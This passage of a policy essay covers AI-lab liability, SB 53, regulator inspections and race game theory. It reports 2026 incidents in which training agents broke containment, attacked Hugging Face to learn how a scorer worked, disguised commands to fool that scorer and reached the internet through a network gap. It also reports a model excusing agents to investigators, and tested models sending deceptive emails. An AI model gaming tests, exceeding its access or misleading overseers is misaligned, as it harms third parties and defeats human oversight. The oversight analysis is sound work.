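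Labs may obey for other reasons, such as avoiding publicity about a violation. A separate Californian law, AB 2013, provides some evidence. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, but it contains no penalty of its own, so the attorney general has to enforce it through general consumer law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without going to court, while xAI sued to block the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement because xAI had described its trade secrets only in general terms.

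Publishing a summary costs little, however, and companies appear to do worse on promises that are more expensive to keep. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed about their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%. For protecting model weights from theft, one of the more expensive promises, the average was 17%. A low score may mean that a company kept its security measures secret, so the study measures what outsiders could confirm more than what the companies did.

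### Suing a lab over its experiments

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in and other escapes, using two bodies of law far older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state alleges, under the Unfair Competition Law, that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems. The state also argues that OpenAI's development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a large number of people.

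Other states had already sued over chatbots. Florida's June 2026 case accused OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's dangers from its users (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). By November at least eight states had sued over harm to children and other users. Unlike those cases, which are about a product that OpenAI chose to sell, California's is about experiments on models that nobody outside the company was using. A win for California would therefore give labs a reason to be careful long before release.

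The penalty could vary enormously depending on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, or about four minutes of revenue. If the court instead counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

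The other remedies could matter more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices under a court order, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could impose detailed rules on how OpenAI tests its models, which the legislature never did. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

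One advantage of liability is that a state can use it without passing a new law. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A judgment will take much longer, but a lab that expects to lose may change its methods well before then.

#### When the damage exceeds what a lab can pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose an accident that would cause $1 trillion of harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A lab with $200 billion of assets can lose no more than those assets, so its expected liability is $200 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

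Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap by making other companies' money available to pay for damage a lab causes, and it can reward precautions with lower premiums. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, which together provide about $16 billion. The same amount would cover less than 2% of a trillion-dollar AI accident. Insurance is better suited to the smaller accidents, such as break-ins, that labs are already causing.

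Insurers also need a record of past claims to set a fair premium, and there have been few claims involving frontier AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. A government that wants insurers to police the labs would probably have to make the insurance compulsory and, at first, share some of the risk.

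### Staff, customers and owners

Employees often know about a danger before anyone outside does. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who complained every month and report to directors every quarter.

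These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect warnings to the press. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether models follow human intentions, stayed in his job and put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

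Governments can act quickly through public contracts because they can change what they buy without regulating anyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every buyer, from defence ministries to hospitals, to ask who can stop a supplier's system if it is dangerous and who outside the company checks it. They argue that a hospital can adopt AI faster if it can show a patient or a court that someone competent checked the product. This approach should work well for product faults but less well for dangers in a lab's private experiments, because those don't affect how the hospital treats its patients.

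Governments can also use their purchasing power to loosen limits on AI. In early 2026 the US Defense Department moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to drop its restrictions on some military uses of its models. SB 53 leaves room for similar pressure because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

OpenAI's unusual structure gave California and Delaware leverage that they do not have over most companies. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, so the company needed the consent of both states' attorneys general to reorganise into a form that investors preferred. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes how the two officials told the board that its plan was "subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety". OpenAI then signed a binding agreement in 2025 that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each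 model, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The states got these commitments within months and without a vote. The committee did not prevent the break-in less than a year later, and the official who had signed the agreement eventually sued the company. Most of the states' leverage came from an approval that OpenAI needed only once. Other labs are ordinary companies or have structures of their own, so this method would be hard to use on them.

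### What labs changed in 2025 and 2026

Some changes to the labs' own safety rules fit the race model closely. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, *TIME* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company reasoned that stopping would not help if others carried on.

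OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company's practices meet SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It covers models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. OpenAI presents the document as an explanation of existing practices, some of which it says already went beyond the law. The law clearly led OpenAI to publish a document that officials can compare with its conduct, but it is much less clear whether the law made any model safer.

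#### The August pause

The largest changes followed incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributed the company's slowdown to the July break-in and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

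OpenAI also set itself a time limit for responding to alarms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors would alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then had to pause the training run or test unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

#### The September pause

The procedure failed about a month later. On 20 September an agent in training was searching an offline copy of the web for information about a person. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses, reached a public chatbot on the live internet and asked it for help 18 times. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic off-switch did not work and that staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the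 alert, five times the limit OpenAI had announced in August.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, it also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. These measures went beyond what was needed to repair the network.

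Some of the changes have lasted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training without any access to the live internet, strong models that constantly test the barriers, and reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That fixes the slow shutdown, but a slow decision to give the order would still leave an agent running.

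Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days and covered only part of OpenAI's work, while sales of its existing models continued. OpenAI gave up at most an eighth of the seven-month American lead over China. It had more to lose to Anthropic and Google, which are much closer to it than Chinese labs are.

#### What caused the changes

OpenAI attributes both pauses to an incident, and the timing supports that explanation. Legal pressure may also have contributed. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers about the break-in in August, so the company's lawyers could anticipate a lawsuit. California's suit came too late to have caused either pause.

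Staff may influence labs, but this is hard to prove. Amodei called for a slowdown and promised outside evaluators permanent access only days after Coxon resigned. But the call also followed months of incidents, and Anthropic stood to gain if its rivals slowed down too.

Customers seem to have had little influence. OpenAI said it would not charge them for the extra monitoring, which suggests it did not think they would pay for it.

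### Who can stop a lab

A lab that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that real control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to matter, and who are held accountable if they fail to. As far as they could tell in October 2026, no lab had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop anything. Outside evaluators could inspect and warn, and investors could refuse money, but neither could halt a training run.

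They recommend starting with a step a lab can take alone. The lab would publish who can stop a training run or release, whether anyone has ever used or tested that power, and how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would also publish how long it took to build each new model and how long an independent team took to check it. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until July. A lab that regularly takes two months to understand a warning should not be training its next model in the meantime, and publishing the build and checking times would help outsiders notice the problem.

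This step would reveal nothing to rivals about a lab's capabilities, so it avoids the danger that public information poses in the race model. It would not stop anything by itself, so the paper also proposes a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to halt the largest training runs and the riskiest releases. The labs would pay into a common fund, so that no lab paid its own supervisor, and the power to halt would take effect only once enough labs had signed. But a lab facing an expensive halt could leave the contract, restructure or move the work abroad, so the paper concludes that lasting supervision needs a law.

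The proposal draws on fifty older institutions, including referees, bank supervisors and product recalls. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the examples themselves and call them "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors also work on tools for recording decisions, so they have an interest in the proposal's first step. Their distinction between checking and stopping is still useful because it applies to every measure discussed here. SB 53 requires labs to publish and report, but only a court order could make OpenAI stop.

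### Does a rule have to bind every lab?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues a strong version of the view that pressure on one lab cannot work. He describes a trap with five conditions: there are many players, each player's choice harms the others, each player does better by racing whatever the others do, everyone would be better off if all held back, and nobody can enforce an agreement. He finds all five in AI and concludes that only a change to the structure of competition would help. In December 2025 he wrote that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize".

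OpenAI paused twice in the following year while at least one close rival carried on. The pauses were short, but they are hard to explain if a lab always gains more by racing. Dasdan treats restraint as a yes-or-no choice, but a lab can choose how much to spend on monitoring and how long to wait. Armstrong and colleagues allow for degrees of restraint, and a small addition to their model shows what pressure on one lab could do.

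Suppose that in the two-team case with 50% risk, a team that causes a disaster must pay damages equal to a quarter of the value of winning. The equations then give these results:

| Who is liable | Safety of team A | Safety of team B | Chance that A wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% | 30% |
| Only A | 0.67 | 0.60 | 44% | 37% |

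Holding only Team A liable reduces risk by about two-thirds as much as holding both teams liable. Team B also becomes more careful, though it isn't liable, because a cautious rival is easier to beat without taking as much risk. Team A becomes less likely to win, so a lab that is the only one held liable will press for the same rule to cover everyone.

Some of the example's assumptions favour liability. The damages are large compared with the prize, while the fines in SB 53 are tiny. Both teams know about the rule and trust it to work, and the company survives to pay the damages. With five teams instead of two, one team's caution would do less to calm the others.

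So far, a single lab under pressure has accepted weeks of delay and a 20% increase in some of its computing costs. No lab has accepted a delay of many months while its rivals carried on, and Anthropic withdrew a promise that might have required one. Governments can therefore expect liability and disclosure rules to improve containment and monitoring at individual labs, but a long slowdown would require a rule that covers all the leading labs.

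Liability also works only if the people suing can find out what the lab did. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated and published detailed reports. If the state is right, its lawyers know about the 80 losses of control mainly because OpenAI chose to report them. Labs that expect such reports to be used against them in court have a reason to disclose less.

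## What regulators can see inside developers

A government can learn about an AI lab by reading its published reports, testing its models or putting inspectors in its offices. If it only reads the reports, it relies on what the lab chooses to disclose. Testing reveals more, and inspection more still, but most governments need a lab's permission to see anything the public cannot.

### Levels of access

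| Access | What outsiders can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The lab's own account of its rules, tests and incidents | Whatever the lab leaves out |
| Queries to a released model | What the finished product can do | Its training, and every unreleased model |
| Early access to a model | Dangerous abilities, before the public can use them | Models the lab never means to release |
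| Internal models and training records | How models behave inside the lab, and often why | Records that nobody thinks to request |
| Staff on site | What employees know and which records exist | Whatever the contract excludes or nobody has time to read |

Published reports cost a regulator almost nothing, and California and New York now require them from the largest developers. But the developer decides what goes in them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers read five passages left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

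Testing a released model lets outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, showed that DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind than DeepSeek's own results implied. It needed nobody's permission, because anyone can download the model. Its staff first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that their setup worked. With a closed model, outsiders can test only the version with safeguards. If it refuses to help design a pathogen, they cannot tell whether it lacks the ability.

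Early access solves that problem when the lab supplies a version without the safeguards. Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026) reports that CAISI tests models with some safeguards reduced or removed, and that it had made more than 40 assessments by May 2026. Officials may also find a danger in time to delay the launch. But pre-release tests cover only models that a lab plans to release. They would not have covered the research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended it as a product.

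Seeing models like that one requires deeper access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR study their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used this access and other unpublished information to assess the risks from AI agents working inside the labs. No law required the four rivals to agree to this. But such an assessment soon goes out of date, and this one closed in mid-March. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that by early May, agents in OpenAI's security tests were leaving one another notes in a software repository. That practice grew into the message board behind the break-in.

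Evaluators on site can look for problems that nobody listed in advance. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### What governments can demand

#### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal right to inspect AI developers. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, on schedule, although the EU had postponed other parts of the Act. The office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer that refuses to provide documents or access to a model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. In extreme cases the Commission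 can also restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked some developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use. It sent the other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so most of the requests concerned copyright and transparency, not safety. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

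Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office's safety requests to the two labs followed two incidents, the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found the documents the labs volunteered insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the law, argue that it does not apply to research, testing or development. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes the Commission's reply that it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. On that reading, the office could investigate an experiment after it had gone wrong, but would still have trouble inspecting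 one before then, when an inspection would be most useful.

The office may also need cooperation from Washington. The US government had restricted the spread of Anthropic's Mythos model outside the country, and Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency could test it only after months of negotiation. An EU official conceded that this could happen again.

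#### The United States

Most leading labs are American, but the federal government inspects them with their consent. OpenAI and Anthropic made testing agreements with CAISI in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Desmarais (2026) reports in *Tech giants agree to US government AI testing* that the tests cover hacking, biological and chemical risks.

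Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can also voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a compulsory licence. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

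Officials agreed on the details with the largest companies in August and kept them secret. Nolan's sources told her that the framework covers only closed models, and that companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible. By then a lab may have used a model internally for weeks. One reported term would partly address this by limiting lab employees' access to the model during the review.

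On 29 September six companies also signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes these commitments as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but securities law prescribes what those auditors must check, whereas the accord lets the AI companies set their own standards. Separate federal guidance, also voluntary, calls for labs to report incidents in training and testing to the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

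The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become less open. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent director and has been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

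#### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, but it too can test unreleased models only if developers agree. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested Mythos 5 only two months earlier. Officials were concerned, but they had no power to order the test or fine Anthropic for refusing.

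| | EU AI Office | US CAISSI and 2026 framework | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can compel information | Yes | No | No |
| Can test a model without consent | Yes, by legal order | Only if anyone can use it | Only if anyone can use it |
| Penalty for refusal | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue | None | None |
| Models used only inside a lab | Disputed | If the lab offers them | If the lab offers them |
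| Resources | About 125 staff | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year |

### Evaluators inside the labs

A month after news of its refusal in Britain, Anthropic gave METR, a private group, much deeper access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

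METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out limited reviews and needs permission to publish. A middle group of evaluators sees more than SecureBio and can publish freely.

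OpenAI has promised to introduce a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic's terms are better than those any government except the EU could obtain by law, and they cover internal models without a dispute about what counts as testing. METR's team also got access quickly, by mid-October, after Amodei proposed the idea in his September essay. But Anthropic can still narrow or end the access, and readers of a redacted report have to trust that the assessors would object if the lab had hidden something important.

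### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in is the best evidence so far of what close access can reveal. Agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July. On the evening of 29 July, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, arrived at OpenAI. They spent six days there over three visits (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

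They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to capture "flags", pieces of data that prove a break-in. Mistakes in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to beat.

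This finding depended on the agents' recorded reasoning, and it changes which remedy makes sense. A regulator who thought the agents were trying to get the answers might order labs to store them more securely, but that would have made no difference here because the agents could already produce the answers themselves.

The amount of data also affected what the investigators could learn. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196, covering most of the agents that had used the message board. The investigators then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. The agent that usually used the name had given out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. If the investigators had made only the single two-day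 visit originally planned, they might not have identified this agent as the main organiser.

OpenAI controlled the limits of the investigation. It set the dates, and the agreed scope excluded its safeguards, its planned fixes and the agents' later intrusion into its own computers. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had used more than a hundred.

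METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but they could not run every model or search the training data. They can therefore explain what the agents were trying to do much better than how training produced that behaviour.

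Investigators can be misled even when they have good records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators caught the model making errors and excusing the agents' conduct, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them.

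METR took no payment, but its staff acknowledge that they worried a harsh report would discourage labs from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested a law giving neutral investigators the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, which does not require the airline's permission.

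Voluntary access did seem to produce more information than legal force. If California's complaint against OpenAI is accurate, state lawyers with subpoenas received little beyond public information, while METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks. OpenAI had less to fear from METR, which could embarrass the company but was not preparing to sue it.

The public had to wait longer, until METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Inspectors already on site in May might have investigated the agents' first notes, or they might have missed the notes' importance, as OpenAI's own engineers did.

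### What limits inspectors besides law

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic's six embedded assessors are a large team by comparison, since they cover only one company, but they may still be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

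AI can do some of the reading, but it is expensive. In six days, METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. Twenty-five investigations on that scale would use up the whole annual budget of CAISSI, the federal testing centre. METR, a charity, raised about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and now has several times CAISSI's resources.

Governments also compete with the labs for staff. Most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year, and frontier labs pay experienced researchers several times that. A government can get around this with special pay scales or by hiring contractors. But higher pay will not keep good people if their jobs are insecure. CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months.

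The NSA's test for covered models may be classified, which would further shrink the pool of people who can run it, because they would need security clearances that often take months to get. Outside scientists without clearance could not check the method, and the results may never reach state regulators or foreign governments. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help an attacker, but hiding which companies have agreed to what is harder to justify.

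Testing dangerous models also requires skill at containing them. In July the UK institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. This happened at one of the most experienced government testers. A new agency that rushed to examine every internal model could cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. The Commission's plan to build its own secure test environments is therefore sensible, even if it delays the first evaluations.

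Labs also have a fair security objection to inspectors, because each additional person with access to model weights or training methods is another target for spies. Anthropic reduces that risk by withholding architecture details from METR, which can still examine how Anthropic's models behave.

### Would bank-style supervision work?

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the government examiners who work in large banks' offices all year. A proposal in the *Wall Street Journal* would have public officials supervise frontier labs in a similar way. Koonin sees merit in continuous contact, confidential disclosure and the power to require fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. Confidentiality would also ease the conflict between disclosure and lawsuits if a law kept what labs told their examiners out of court.

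He objects that banks cannot leave. They need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so a supervisor can threaten to put them out of business. He argues that an AI lab could move abroad, spread out its operations or publish its models. How easily it could do so depends on what ties it to one place.

Data centres are the strongest tie keeping leading American AI labs in the United States. Most of the world's AI compute is there, and no other country has enough spare capacity to house one of these labs soon. Labs rent most of their compute, so they could in principle lease it elsewhere, but their existing contracts run for years and would be expensive to abandon.

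The US government can make it harder for a lab to move abroad by restricting exports of chips and models. It can require a licence to export advanced chips to the country the lab moves to, as it now does for data centres that serve Chinese companies. It has also restricted where Anthropic could send Mythos, so a lab that tried to leave might need permission to take its own models.

Customers tie a lab to every large market, wherever it is based. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Dubai, it would still want to sell in the United States and Europe, and the EU can fine companies based anywhere. Staff also tie a lab to its location, though less strongly. A lab that opens an office abroad cannot make its researchers emigrate, and rivals in San Francisco would gladly hire those who stayed.

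Publishing a model is a poor way for a lab to avoid inspection, because outsiders can study a published model more thoroughly than a closed one, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The lab would escape control over how people used that model, but regulators could still ask about the next one it was training.

Koonin's objection is therefore weak for the United States, which has all of these ties and hardly any legal power to inspect. It is stronger for the EU, which has the legal power but relies mostly on its customers for leverage, and strongest for the UK, which is a smaller market. Koonin also points out that none of this lets an American supervisor see inside labs in China.

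Labs have no equivalent of a bank charter, which a bank would lose by refusing to let examiners in. Governments could create similar leverage by making inspection a condition of something labs need. The Texas grid audit worked this way, since developers who ignored it risked losing their place in the queue. The federal government could add a similar condition to its contracts without creating a new licensing system.

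Bank supervision also shows that regulators can see a problem without getting it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that examiners had not forced the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. Examiners who spend years at one company may come to sympathise with it, which is why bank supervisors rotate their staff. Koonin adds that record-keeping requirements can turn into "compliance theater".

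### The price of better access

Access is probably the cheapest major constraint to change. Placing 20 full-time inspectors at each of five leading labs would cost $50 million a year, assuming a full cost of $500,000 per inspector, which is enough to compete for good people. If inspectors at every lab also used AI for analysis at the rate METR did, all year round, the computing would add about $120 million. The total of $170 million is 17 times CAISI's budget but less than 0.02% of the roughly $1 trillion a year that companies are spending on AI chips and data centres. The subsidy for TSMC's Arizona plants would fund the programme for almost 39 years.

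Access can also change faster than chip supply or market structure. METR's investigators were inside OpenAI 18 days after the attack began, and the EU sent its first requests within four weeks of gaining the power to make them. The labs resist inspections less than they would resist a cap on training, because an inspection does not by itself slow them down.

The arrangements that are quickest to set up are also the easiest to reverse. Anthropic could refuse the British institute access without breaking a law, and CAISSI stopped publishing without a vote in Congress. Lasting access would require a statute covering models used only inside a lab, and inspectors whose funding does not depend on annual budget negotiations. New York already charges large developers for its new office. A federal levy to pay for the $170 million programme would cost each of the five labs about $34 million a year,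 or roughly six hours of OpenAI's revenue.

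## Rivalry between states and the checking of agreements

Inspections would hardly slow American labs, but a cap on training would, and its opponents can always say it hands the lead to China. That fear has already affected American policy. Koonin recounts that President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June 2026 order on model testing, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, which never became law. Abiri reports that its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive wants a slower pace, argues that democracies must stay ahead.

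### The race as a game

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 0 and staying level is worth 5. Racing can also cause an accident that harms both states equally, wherever it starts. The chance of an accident is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do. If an accident costs each state 20, a state that races alone expects 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8. These invented numbers give the following payoffs:

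| | Accident costs 20 | Accident costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races | 8 for the racer, −2 for the other | 4 for the racer, −6 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −4 each |

When the loss from an accident is 20, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 8 rather than 5 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than −2 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 2 each, although each would get 5 if both held back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result by defining a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure.

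When an accident costs 60, each state does best by doing the same as its rival. Racing against a state that holds back now brings 4 instead of 5, but holding back against a racer is still a mistake. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it is the better description of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when:

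5*q* − 6(1 − *q*) > 4*q* − 4(1 − *q*), which means *q* > 2/3

If the harm from an accident is 80, a 25% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make holding back the best choice. If the harm is above 100, holding back is best even against a rival that races. The exact figures depend on the assumption that a second racer adds less risk than the first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds a similar game in which the choice depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI and uncertainty about the technology.

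Both states have to fear an accident, however. If one state would lose 60 in an accident and the other only 20, the second will race, and the first is then better off racing too.

Checking can make an agreement work even when neither state fears accidents much. Suppose the harm from an accident is set at 20 and both states have promised to hold back. If one cheats and the other finds out early, both race and the cheater gets 2. If the other never finds out, the cheater gets 8. At a 50% chance of detection, cheating brings an average of 5, the same as keeping the promise. At any higher chance, cheating brings less. Detection has to come before the cheater has gained a useful lead.

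The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have a similar structure. Two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each. Two who always develop unsafely expect 68 each, before accounting for the risk that each loses everything. Unsafe development is better for both until that risk exceeds about 13%. The experiment found that players who fall behind develop less safely, which suggests that a government will accept more danger when it is losing than when it is comfortably ahead.

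### Could a large training site be hidden?

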